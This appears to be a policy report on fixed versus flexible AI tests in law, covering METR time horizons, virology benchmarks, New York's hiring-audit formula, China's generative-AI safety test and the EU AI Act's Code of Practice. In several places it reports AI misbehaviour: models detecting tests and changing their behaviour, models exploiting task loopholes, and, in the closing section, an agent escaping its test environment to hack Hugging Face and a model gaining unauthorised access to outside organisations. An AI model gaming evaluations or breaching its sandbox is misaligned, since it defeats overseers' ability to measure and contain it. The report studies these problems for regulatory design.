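The EU took eight months to amend its AI Act in 2026. Suppose legislators notice the problem when models' time horizons reach four hours, about seven months after their own law passes. Time horizons would reach 16 hours in another seven months, before an equally quick amendment was finished. Ordinary rulemaking could be much slower. The EPA approved its hexane method 40 months after proposing it. If the pace held, time horizons would double 11 times in 40 months, growing by a factor of about 2,000.

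Emergency rules can take effect within a week, as the American controls on AI chips did in 2023. They would shorten the legal delay, but someone would still have to write and check the new tasks.

Starting with a much harder test helps less than one might expect. In July 2025, the research organisation Epoch AI launched Tier 4, the hardest part of its FrontierMath mathematics benchmark. The best model then scored about 5 percent, within the 0.1 to 10 percent range that El Filali and Bedar recommend for a new test. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on a revised version and solved the last problem that no AI had solved, according to the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI. Epoch declared the tier saturated, 14 months after its launch.

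El Filali and Bedar report that Ofir Press suggests starting with an even harder benchmark, one on which models could improve threefold and still score zero. Such a test would stay useful for longer, and a legislature could use it as an alarm for when a model first solves something. But until then every model would score zero, so a regulator couldn't use the test to see which was closest to the danger.

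### Why longer tasks are harder to make

Timing people on tasks becomes more expensive as the tasks get longer. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, an essay on LessWrong, calculates that timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take over 3,200 hours and cost more than a million dollars. Those hours exceed the human time in the whole 2025 study. The table applies the same arithmetic to other task lengths, starting from a one-hour horizon.

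| Longest task | Useful life, doubling every 7 months | Useful life, doubling every 3.6 months | Timing two people on 50 tasks of that length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 hours | 28 months | 14 months | 1,600 hours |
| 64 hours | 42 months | 22 months | 6,400 hours |
| 256 hours | 56 months | 29 months | 25,600 hours |

At the faster pace, each fourfold increase in the cost of timing people keeps the test useful for only about seven more months. METR has avoided some of this cost by estimating how long tasks take people instead of timing them. As of January 2026, it had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, so its task times were least reliable for the long tasks needed to test the best models.

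Cotra doubts that the measure will stay meaningful for very long tasks. One person has to hold a one-hour debugging problem in mind from start to finish, but a month-long project usually divides into pieces that several people can work on at once, so it may be a collection of shorter tasks. If so, an AI system that can reliably do 80-hour tasks might make progress on projects of almost any size, and a test with 500-hour tasks would add little.

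Scoring is a separate problem, because the tasks that are easiest to put in a test are those where a computer can check the answer, and developers can also train models most effectively on those tasks. METR has begun to add tasks that require judgement. In one, it asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues found that models are improving on hard-to-score tasks too, but a regulator could not yet rely on a model to write its next test.

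Models also increasingly say when they think they are being tested. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) quotes the 2026 International AI Safety Report's conclusion that models alter their behaviour accordingly. This could distort test results as Volkswagen's software did, and longer or harder tasks alone would not prevent it.

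### Two biology tests with different answers

A test can also be misleading on the day a law adopts it. In 2025, two teams studied whether AI could help with work on viruses, and their results suggested different answers.

*Virology Capabilities Test* (Götting, Medeiros and colleagues, 2025) presents 322 questions about practical problems in virology laboratories. OpenAI's o3 model answered 43.8 percent correctly. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1 percent on questions matched to their specialities. A regulator who relied on this test would have concluded that the model could give expert advice to anyone who asked.

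Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested what happened when novices tried to use such advice. From June to August 2025, 153 novices attempted real laboratory tasks that together stood in for the work of producing a virus from genetic material. About half were randomly assigned to use AI models, and the rest to use only the internet. Four people in the AI group (5.2 percent) completed the core set of tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6 percent), a difference that was not statistically significant.

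The two results are compatible, because a model can correctly explain why an experiment failed without giving a beginner the manual skill to do it properly. The trial more closely measures the danger that a model might help an untrained person make a weapon. But it is statistically weaker evidence, because so few people finished that the researchers would probably have missed even a doubling of the completion rate. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, and when the researchers pooled the results, they estimated that AI help raised success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4. The uncertainty ranged from 0.74, a substantial reduction, to 2.62.

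The trial was also slow. Its results appeared in February 2026, about six months after the last sessions. If METR's time horizon doubled every 3.6 months, it would more than triple in that time, though ability in biology may grow at a different rate. A law that required such a trial before every release would delay each model by months or leave developers relying on results for an older model. If the law set only a standard, a regulator could accept the question test as a quick screen and require a trial when the score was high.

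The same mismatch appears in ordinary office work. Kelly Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Epoch gave six models real tasks from its own work, and that none met the standard it expects of employees. The six included the two models at the top of Epoch's index, which combines results from many benchmarks.

### What old tasks preserve

The main argument for fixing a test despite all this is that people can compare results over time only if the test stays the same. METR could find the seven-month trend because it gave the same tasks to models from 2019 to 2025. If every developer chose a new test each year, a regulator would not know whether a higher score meant a more dangerous model or an easier test. El Filali and Bedar similarly note that developers rerun old tests after changing a model, because a sudden drop of 20 points shows that something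 has broken even if the score itself means little.

METR's January 2026 update shows how to change a test while keeping some ability to compare models. It removed 15 of the original 170 tasks, revised 53 and added 73. Many of the old tasks had confusing instructions, scoring errors or loopholes that models could exploit, and a law that fixed the set would have kept those faults. METR then ran 14 older models on the new set, and some of their measured time horizons changed a great deal even though the models were the same.

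| Model | Horizon on the old set | Horizon on the new set |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 60 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes |

Without the second column, a regulator who measured a new model at 214 minutes might have concluded that it was 55 percent better than GPT-5. The new set also shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. Because METR had results on both sets, it could attribute the change mainly to the tasks rather than faster progress.

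Keeping old tasks beside new ones allows results from the two sets to be compared, but only if both sets are used together while each can still distinguish between models. Once every new model passes all the old tasks, those tasks can show if a later model has got worse, but not how much better the others have become. A regulator would therefore have to introduce new tasks before the old ones had clearly stopped distinguishing between models.

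It would also need access to old models. METR did not retest GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 because doing so would have required significant changes to its tools. Developers had withdrawn some other models. METR managed to run two models on the new tasks before developers withdrew them. A law could help without prescribing any test, by requiring developers to keep retired models available to evaluators.

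Keeping the same tasks isn't enough to make results comparable, because results also depend on the software and prompts used with them. When METR moved the original tasks to a different testing program, its time-horizon estimate for OpenAI's o3 fell from 94 minutes to 78. A law could fix the software and prompts as well, but newer models may need different ones to show their full ability. One fixed procedure therefore can't be relied on both to keep results comparable and to measure the most a model can do.

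A law could instead require developers to run a small set of old tasks in the old way for comparison, alongside whatever current test the standard requires. Only the current test would be used to decide whether a model is safe to release. The tasks and human timings already exist, so the extra work would mostly be running the tasks and checking the results. METR's whole evaluation typically takes at least one to two weeks. The law would also need to make developers keep the result of every run, because nobody can recalculate a horizon from the final score alone if the calculation turns out to be wrong. In March 2026, METR corrected a curve-fitting mistake that had affected its published horizons.

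## AI rules in New York City and China that fix the test

Regulators in New York City and China have already written detailed AI tests into their rules. New York's test measures bias in software that screens job applicants, and China's checks whether chatbots and similar services produce content that the state considers illegal or harmful. Neither test was designed for frontier risks such as biological weapons, but they are the nearest working examples of prescribed AI tests.

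### New York City's bias calculation

New York's City Council passed Local Law 144 in November 2021. It bars employers from using software to screen people for a job or promotion unless an independent auditor has tested the software for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results. The statute gives little detail on how to do the test. It defines the audit as "an impartial evaluation by an independent auditor" that must check whether the tool affects people differently by race, ethnicity or sex. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection then fixed the calculation in a rule, which the City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) reproduces with the statute.

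The auditor first finds each group's selection rate, the share of its applicants that the tool moves forward. The impact ratio compares that rate with the most successful group's:

impact ratio = group's selection rate / highest group's selection rate

If the tool advances 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, the selection rates are 50 and 30 percent, and the impact ratio for women is 0.6. The auditor calculates these figures for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and combinations such as Hispanic women. For tools that give scores instead of decisions, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants.

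Local Law 144 fixes how to score the test but sets no pass mark. Federal guidelines on hiring discrimination use the same ratio and treat anything below 0.8, a threshold lawyers call the four-fifths rule, as a sign that a hiring process needs investigating. Under the city's law, an employer could publish a ratio of 0.6 and go on using the tool. The department's rule includes a worked example of software that scores applicants for "culture fit", in which Asian women have a ratio of 0.33, and attaches no consequence to that result.

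### What the ratio leaves out

The impact ratio does not measure whether a tool picks good candidates. Software that chose applicants by lottery would score close to 1.0 for every large group. The required calculation covers only race, ethnicity and sex, so a tool could reject everyone over 50 and still have perfect ratios.

The version of the ratio used for scores can miss bias among the highest scorers. Suppose a tool scores 100 men and 100 women, and 50 of each are above the median. The ratio is 1.0, even if the ten highest scorers are all men and the employer interviews only those ten.

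In small groups, one person can change the result. The culture-fit example includes four Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander men, three of whom score above the median, for a ratio of 1.0. If only two had, the ratio would be 0.67. The rule therefore lets auditors leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2 percent of the data. In another of the department's examples, with about 2,600 applicants, an auditor could leave all 41 Native Americans out of the ratios. The auditor must still publish the group's size and selection rate, so a reader who knows the formula could work out the missing ratio.

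Employers that use the same software can also rely on a single audit of their combined data, which may hide disparities at individual employers. Suppose two employers each have 100 male and 100 female applicants. One advances 50 men and 30 women, and the other advances 30 men and 50 women. Each employer has a ratio of 0.6, but together they advance 80 of 200 men and 80 of 200 women, so the combined ratio is 1.0.

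### How many employers published an audit

The law took effect in July 2023. That autumn, 155 Cornell University students checked 391 employers for evidence of compliance, spending up to half an hour on each. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) reports that 18 of the employers had posted an audit and 13 had posted the notice that tells applicants about the software. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City, 14 had posted an audit and 12 had posted the notice.

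Most of the employers studied hire Cornell graduates, so the figures may not hold for shops or restaurants. The figures may also be too high even for similar employers, because the researchers drew their sample from a list to which they had added employers they already knew had posted audits.

Wright and colleagues could not determine how many employers were breaking the law, because an employer without a posted audit might not use such software or might have decided that the law did not apply. They call this "null compliance", meaning that the absence of an audit shows neither compliance nor a violation. The department's rule covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers with identical software can therefore have different duties, and an outsider cannot see how much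 weight either gives to a score. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One company posted an audit with a long disclaimer that its tool was not covered.

The published results were suspiciously good. The 18 employers had posted 13 different reports, because some shared a software vendor, and nine of the 386 impact ratios in those reports were below 0.8. Yet in interviews for a companion study, auditors said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, had ratios below 0.8. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then did not post it. Another employer had taken down a report that showed ratios below 0.8 for two groups, though it may have stopped using the tool.

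Employers have a reason to hide a bad result. A fine of $1,500 a day comes to at most $547,500 a year, and only if the city finds out. A published ratio below 0.8 is evidence for a federal discrimination case, which could cost more, and no law protects an employer from being sued over figures that the city made it publish. Wright and colleagues could not prove that employers were withholding bad audits, but the numbers are what one would expect if they were. Unlike Volkswagen, which had to cheat on its emissions test to get a good published result, an employer in New York can run the test honestly and keep the result private.

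### The state's audit of enforcement

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, called the city's enforcement of the law "ineffective". According to the law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city department had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits.

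The department had a workbook for such reviews but had not used it or consulted the city's technology office. It mostly waited for complaints, which often did not reach it. When state auditors called the city's 311 helpline to ask about hiring software, operators sent 75 percent of the calls to the wrong place. According to the Comptroller's newsletter, reposted by 100percentbronx (2025), the department also had trouble finding violations when employers did not disclose their use of AI.

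The department agreed to most of the recommendations. It promised to route complaints properly, train staff, write down its procedures and, where appropriate, ask companies to demonstrate their tools. A demonstration could help settle whether the law covers a tool, which a published audit cannot do. In its alert *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale expects the department's enforcement in general to become more aggressive, because the department has more money, more staff and a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who came from the Federal Trade Commission. These changes should produce more audits and better reviews of them, but the formula stays the same.

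### China's test of generated content

China's test is much more detailed. In 2023 the government issued rules for generative AI services offered to the public. The rules require a security assessment for services that could shape public opinion or mobilise people. In February 2024, TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, set out how to do this assessment in *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (TC260-003). In April 2025, the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China followed with a national standard, *Cybersecurity Technology* (GB/T 45654-2025), which took effect that November.

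Both versions list 31 risks in five groups. Eight are violations of "socialist core values", such as inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, harming the national image, or promoting terrorism. Nine are kinds of discrimination. Five are commercial violations, such as infringing intellectual property, and seven are violations of other people's rights, including privacy. The last two, inaccurate and unreliable content, apply to services with higher safety requirements, such as medical information services.

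The developer writes at least 2,000 questions covering all 31 risks. These should include at least 50 questions on each political or discrimination risk and 20 on each of the others. Those minimums add up to 1,130, and the developer decides what the other 870 questions are about. It then draws at least 1,000 questions at random, puts them to the model, and has people read the answers. The model passes if at least 90 percent of the answers contain none of the 31 risks. Software must also check the answers to a random draw of at least 1,000 questions, with the same pass rate.

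A separate test covers refusals. The developer writes at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and 500 that it should answer, and tests the model on at least 300 from each set. The questions it should answer must include some on China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", as well as on gender, age and health. This stops a developer from passing by making the model refuse anything sensitive.

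The numbers barely changed between the two versions, but their formal status did.

| Part of the test | Requirement | Status in 2024 | Status in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main question bank | At least 2,000 questions, updated monthly | Recommended | For reference |
| Sample read by people | At least 1,000 questions | Required | For reference |
| Acceptable answers | At least 90% | Required | Required |
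| Refusals of questions to be refused | At least 95% | Required | For reference |
| Refusals of questions to be answered | At most 5% | Required | For reference |

The 2025 standard keeps one number as a requirement and moves most of the method into an appendix. But a note beside the requirement refers readers to the appendix for the test method, so most companies will probably follow that method.

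### How a recommended standard becomes hard to avoid

GB/T 45654-2025 is formally optional. *GB/T 45654-2025* (2025), a catalogue entry from a seller of Chinese standards, classes it as "recommended". The registration system gives it force. Under TC260-003, companies are to carry out the assessment when they file their service with the regulator, and to submit the report. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, says TC260-003 sets a clear standard for the security assessment in the 2023 rules. The 2025 version likewise says that it supports "filing and registration management". A company could in theory assess its chatbot some other way, but it would have to persuade the officials handling its application.

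Under the earlier version, a company whose measures differed from the document's but had "the same safety effect" could explain and prove this in its report. It still had to mark the item "does not conform", and the report's overall conclusion could then be only that the requirements were "partially met", so a company with a better question bank would have had a worse-looking report. This option did not cover the sample sizes and pass rates. The 2025 version has no equivalence clause, but its methods are for reference only, so a developer may have more room to use others.

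### Preparing for a test that the developer writes

As a safety measure for training, the 2025 standard suggests that developers build a bank of questions that provoke risky answers, use it to "optimize the model", and then test the model again. This is a sensible way to make a model safer. But the developer also writes the questions for the assessment, and the standard does not require them to differ from the training questions, so a company could train its model on the same questions it later uses to assess it. Monthly updates to the question bank would help only if the new questions differed enough from the old ones.

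The developer can also choose easy questions. Suppose a model gives bad answers to 15 percent of the 1,130 questions needed to meet the minimums, and the developer fills the other 870 places with questions the model always answers well. The model would score 91.5 percent on the whole bank and pass. The standard requires the bank to be representative, but the developer is the first to judge whether it is.

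The text allows these things, but that does not show what any company has done. Direct evidence is hard to get because companies send their reports to the regulator and do not have to publish them. TC260-003 lets a company assess itself, though at least three responsible people, including the company's legal representative, must normally sign the report. Regulators and outside testers can also use the 2025 standard as a reference, and if they wrote their own questions, a developer could not train on them in advance. The editors of the English translation, at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, doubt that the stricter measures are enforceable, given the competition among Chinese AI companies and how quickly they release models.

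The sample is large enough that a model with a true rate of 88 percent acceptable answers would pass only about 3 percent of the time. The test's greater statistical weakness is that it uses a single average for all 31 risks. If the bank has 50 questions on promoting terrorism, they make up 2.5 percent of it, so a model that answered all of them badly and everything else well would score about 97.5 percent. It would probably pass the refusal test too, where 20 of the 500 questions could be on that subject. A separate pass mark for each serious risk would fix this without changing the rest of the method.

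### What the fixed tests made possible

New York's formula made the results easy to check. The Comptroller's staff could go through 32 published audits and find missing or faulty items because the rule lists what each audit must contain. This would have been harder if every auditor had chosen a different measure of bias. The city department had the same list but missed nearly all the problems, so enforcing such a rule still requires competent reviewers.

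The formula also let researchers compare results from different auditors. Wright and colleagues compared 386 ratios with a common benchmark, and the shortage of low ratios suggested that some audits were missing. Scores under the Chinese standard are less comparable. The standard fixes the size of the question bank and the pass mark but leaves the questions to the developer, so a company that reports 93 percent may simply have written easier questions than one that reports 91. New York fixes the calculation but leaves the data to the employer. In both cases, the company being tested influences the part that the rule left open.

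Both rules make the duties clear to anyone who accepts that the rules apply. An employer in New York knows which ratios to publish, and a Chinese developer knows how many of its model's answers must be acceptable. Wright and colleagues also credit the New York law with making employers reconsider whether they need these tools. One company told them it had stopped using them for jobs in the city. But the law was least clear about which tools it covered, and employers mainly used that ambiguity to avoid the test. A law on frontier models would have less trouble with this, because there are few developers and they are well known.

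### Who chose the tests and how they can change

The New York department had a fairly strong claim to choose the method. It held public hearings on two drafts and changed both in response to comments, and it took its formula from long-standing federal guidelines that employers' lawyers already knew. However, that familiarity also makes a published ratio very useful to someone suing the employer.

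In China, about 40 organisations drafted the 2025 standard, including universities, government institutes and companies that have to meet it, such as Baidu, Alibaba and DeepSeek. The companies brought knowledge that officials probably lacked, but they also helped set the pass mark for their own models. The choice of risks raises a separate legitimacy problem, because one score covers both privacy violations and harm to the national image, and a reader outside China may well accept the first test but reject the second.

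Both rules are more flexible than a fixed list of questions in a statute. The New York department changed its calculation for scoring tools between its first and second drafts, which were three months apart. If the calculation had been in the law, the Council would have had to amend it. The final rule requires audits to include the ratios "at a minimum", so auditors can add better tests, but they seem to have had little reason to. The reports that Wright and colleagues found typically contained the required tables with minimal explanation, and a more thorough test could have given others evidence to use against the employer who paid for it.

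If developers make the monthly updates properly, China's test questions stay current without any change to the standard. But the 2025 standard kept all of the committee's 2024 figures for the size of the question bank, the sample and the pass rates, although AI models had changed a great deal in between.

In New York, lawsuits are a greater threat to employers who obey the law than to the law itself. Legal protection for honestly published audits would encourage disclosure, but it could also shield employers who knew that their software discriminated and kept using it. Chinese companies would probably find it hard to challenge the standard in court because it is formally only a recommendation. That spares the regulator some delay, but it also removes one way to correct a bad test.

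### Why a 90 percent pass rate would not work for weapons

TC260-003 tells developers to pay close attention to frontier risks, such as AI that might deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and the use of AI to write malware or make biological or chemical weapons. But none of these is among the 31 risks the test must cover. The 2025 standard does not repeat the warning.

Adding a 32nd risk would not be enough, because the test measures how often a model gives a bad answer to an ordinary question. That is a reasonable measure for insults or false information, where the harm grows with the number of bad answers. But someone who wants help with a weapon needs only one useful answer and can keep asking. If a model gives such an answer 10 percent of the time and attempts are independent, the chance of getting at least one in ten attempts is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent. The standard also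 specifies how many questions to ask but not how hard to try to get a bad answer. In a test for weapons, testers would need to try much harder, and the pass mark would need to apply to the whole series of attempts instead of to each reply.

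## How the EU AI Act sets a standard and leaves the method to a code

The EU requires developers to test for weapons risks, but its law doesn't specify which tests to use. Article 55 of the EU AI Act covers "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", which are roughly the frontier models. Developers must evaluate them "in accordance with standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". The evaluation must include documented adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Article 55 doesn't specify a question set, sample size or pass mark.

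### What the wording requires

The Act does not define a "standardised" protocol. The term could mean that a recognised standards body has approved the procedure, or only that the developer writes it down and follows it the same way each time. The stricter reading is hard to apply for now, because Article 55 provides for a period before any official European standard exists.

Only the Code of Practice, a voluntary document that explains how to comply, defines "state of the art". Its glossary defines the term as the forefront of research and technology, which "goes beyond best practice". Best practice means the methods that developers of these models accept as the best available. Suppose every developer tests for biological risk with multiple-choice questions, while a university laboratory has shown that long practical tasks reveal more danger. The practical tasks are then the state of the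 art, and a developer that uses only the questions falls short of it, even though the questions are best practice.

Article 55 does not tie the required quality of evaluations to a particular date, so the requirement rises as methods improve. Under the Code, a developer assesses a model fully before putting it on the market and reviews its whole safety framework at least once a year. It may reuse earlier assessments only if they still fit the model's risks.

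The requirements for protocols to be standardised and to be state of the art can conflict. Experts need time to agree on a standardised protocol, and it may no longer be state of the art by the time they do. METR's time-horizon test, for example, was close to its limit 14 months after publication.

The developer first decides what counts as the state of the art. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules, can disagree, and the EU's Court of Justice can review any fine. El Filali and Bedar say that the Act requires evaluation by law without defining it in technical terms, which leaves developers to define it while experts still disagree about how to evaluate. They find this restraint understandable because detailed rules would quickly become obsolete. But a developer could learn that its tests were not good enough only from an enforcement decision.

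### From the Act down to the Code

The Commission can fill in some of the detail through its own legal acts. According to the law firm Sorainen, the Commission adopted a regulation on 20 July 2026 that sets out how it will evaluate models itself, including through the software connections that business customers use. The regulation does not specify how developers should run their own tests.

The European Commission also publishes guidance, which is less formal but often more specific. Its *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets the Code's three measures on who inside a company is responsible for managing risk, and turns one of them into a detailed checklist. The checklist is voluntary, but completing it will make it easier for a company to answer the AI Office's questions.

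Most of the detail on testing is in the Code's safety and security chapter, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025). Independent experts appointed by the Commission led the drafting over nine months, with several rounds of comments from developers, civil society groups and other experts. The Commission published the Code on 10 July 2025.

Article 55 lets developers rely on an approved code to demonstrate compliance. This is weaker than a presumption of conformity, because under the Code, following it is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. Signing still reduces the administrative burden and gives more legal certainty than the alternatives, according to the law firm AKD in *General Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The Commission must also take a company's commitments under a code into account when it sets a fine.

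A developer that does not sign the voluntary Code must show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance". It does not need advance permission, as a laboratory does to use an unlisted water test, but it must make its own case for what the state of the art is and why its tests reach it. The Act does not define "adequate", so officials will probably compare those tests with the Code, and the developer may have to explain how its approach differs.

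The final layer is a harmonised standard. Developers who followed it would be presumed to comply with the duties it covered. No such standard seems to be available yet for these models. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (December 2026) describes only two options, signing the Code or complying another way. Article 55 lets developers rely on a code "until a harmonised standard is published", so a standard written by slower committees could eventually replace the Code, which experts wrote in nine months.

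### What the Code requires of an evaluation

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the chapter the clearest statement so far of how the EU expects developers to test frontier models. Every developer that signs must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The Code gives examples of suitable methods, including question sets and trials of how much a model helps people, but does not require any particular one.

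| Part of the evaluation | What the Code requires | Standard or method |
|---|---|---|
| Rigour | Results that are accurate, reproducible and informative about behaviour outside the test | Standard |
| Elicitation | At least the skill of the misusers in the developer's risk scenarios, and the tools that real users will have | Standard |
| Open-ended testing | Some testing that looks for unexpected behaviour | Standard, but it rules out using only fixed question sets |
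| Access for testers | Whatever the test needs, such as the model's internal calculations or a version with few safeguards | Standard with examples |
| Time | Enough to do the work competently, with at least 20 business days "appropriate" for most tests | Close to a method |
| Outside evaluators | Independent testers as well as the developer's own, with two exceptions | Fixes who tests, not how |
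| Evidence for the AI Office | At least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation | Prescribed method |
| Acceptable risk | Measurable levels of risk that the developer sets and justifies | Standard |

The elicitation requirement closely resembles a duty to test as thoroughly as a determined misuser could. It can keep up with new techniques because testers must improve as misusers do. However, the developer writes the misuse scenario, and its testers need less skill if that scenario involves a lone amateur instead of a trained team.

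The developer also sets the level of risk at which it will hold back a model. It must define levels in terms of the model's abilities, include at least one that the model has not reached, leave a safety margin and explain why the remaining risk is acceptable. So the Code lets companies decide first how much risk the public should bear. The AI Office can object, but neither the Act nor the Code sets a numerical risk limit for it to enforce.

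The Code gives 20 days as an example, not a minimum, but the figure is likely to become the norm because a developer that allows 20 days can cite the Code, while one that allows ten has to explain why. The figure suits some methods better than others. METR's evaluation, which typically takes at least one to two weeks, could fit within 20 days, but the laboratory trial with 153 novices, which ran from June to August, could not.

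The first exception to outside testing applies when a developer cannot find a qualified evaluator, for instance after a public call lasting 20 business days. The developer must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk. The second exception covers a model that is at least as safe as an earlier one. The new model must score no higher than the earlier one on simple benchmarks, apart from minor increases that do not materially raise the risk. The developer chooses these benchmarks and gains from a low score, which reverses the usual incentive. Other conditions limit abuse of this exception. The developer must foresee no materially different way for the new model to cause harm and know of no other difference that would materially raise the risk. The earlier model must also have gone through the full assessment itself or have been on the market before the Code appeared, which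 should stop a developer from exempting a long series of models that are each slightly more capable than the last.

The Code is more prescriptive about protecting models from theft than about testing them. It specifies 256-bit encryption for stored models and lists measures such as multi-factor authentication. A developer may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective if it explains the change in its report. Security engineers have had decades to learn which measures work, so a code that names security measures is less likely to require the wrong thing than one that names a test for dangerous abilities.

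Some of the Code's open terms are already becoming more precise. The Code requires outside evaluators to be "adequately qualified" and financially independent of the developer, but does not specify how to measure either. On 15 July 2026, the AI Office presented a draft scoring system for both to experts from 19 organisations. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reports that the experts were positive but raised concerns, and that the office may change its views as the field develops. A score would make decisions easier to predict, but evaluators could then focus on raising their scores rather than becoming more independent.

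### The training-compute threshold

The Act is much more specific about which models Article 55 covers. It has a flexible definition, under which a model has systemic risk if its abilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. But it also presumes systemic risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are basic calculations on decimal numbers. The Act therefore prescribes a method, counting operations, for deciding which models need the stricter tests.

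For a typical language model, a standard approximation is:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the pieces of text it trains on. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 17 trillion tokens takes about 1.02 × 10²⁵ operations, just over the threshold.

Legislators had good reasons to choose this measure. Larger training runs had generally produced more capable models, and a developer can estimate the number of operations before training starts, when there is no model to test yet. A low count is also harder to fake than a low test score. When the Act passed in 2024, only a handful of models exceeded the threshold.

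Since then the threshold has become less accurate in both directions. As computing gets cheaper, models far from the frontier will cross it. The experts who chaired the drafting of the Code's safety chapter assumed that the chapter would apply to between 5 and 15 companies. In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, they warned that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years.

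Developers have also learned to get more ability from fewer operations. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its V3 model, released in December 2024, performed about as well as leading closed models. V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the formula gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly a third of the threshold. A developer can also train a small model on a larger one's outputs, which gives it some of the larger model's ability with far fewer operations.

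The threshold also excludes computation that happens after training. Many recent models reason at length before they answer, and they do better with more time. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, so a model with 100 billion parameters that writes 50,000 tokens of reasoning uses about 10¹⁶ operations on one answer. The Code handles this computation better by having testers adapt how much of it a model may use during a test. But Article 55 applies only to models that the Act already classes as having systemic risk.

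*Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* objects more broadly that regulators like compute thresholds because they are easy to define and measure, although compute is often a poor proxy for harm. It recommends regulating uses and impacts instead. This is a strong argument against using a compute threshold to decide whether a model is safe, but the Act uses its threshold only to decide which developers must investigate whether their models are safe. A dangerous model below the threshold may go untested, which is a worse mistake than making the developer of a harmless model above it pay for an investigation.

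The Act offers a remedy for each. A developer can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite exceeding the threshold. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, based on criteria such as the size and quality of the training data, the number of users, the model's autonomy and the tools it can use (Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER V*, a law firm's copy of this part of the Act). But designation takes time, and the Commission first has to notice the model.

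The Commission can amend the threshold and add benchmarks and other indicators through delegated acts, which take effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object within three months, or six if they extend the deadline. The power to add indicators matters because, as with the American limit on computer exports, raising a number is easier than replacing the measure it applies to. The explicit authority also reduces the risk of litigation, because a court could not rule that only the legislature may change the number, as one did over Europe's road emissions limit.

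Changing the number alone would not solve the problem, because a higher threshold would exempt more of the efficient models along with the ordinary ones, and a lower one would cover more of both. The chairs therefore suggested considering thresholds based on ability as well as raising the number. An ability threshold would fit the Act's definition better, but it would need a benchmark. Developers could deliberately have their models score low on it, and models might reach top scores within a year or so. The Commission's August 2026 announcement on enforcing the Act did not mention a change to the threshold.

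### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties in Article 55 have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, evaluate models itself and order a company to reduce a risk. According to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), it can also impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

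The AI Office sent its first requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI providers, says that developers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about Article 55. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the requests also covered cybersecurity and copyright.

Two incidents that summer gave the office a difficult first case. An OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report, says the office asked both companies for information after finding their voluntary disclosures insufficient. Legal experts dispute whether the Act applies. One possible obstacle is that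 its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release.

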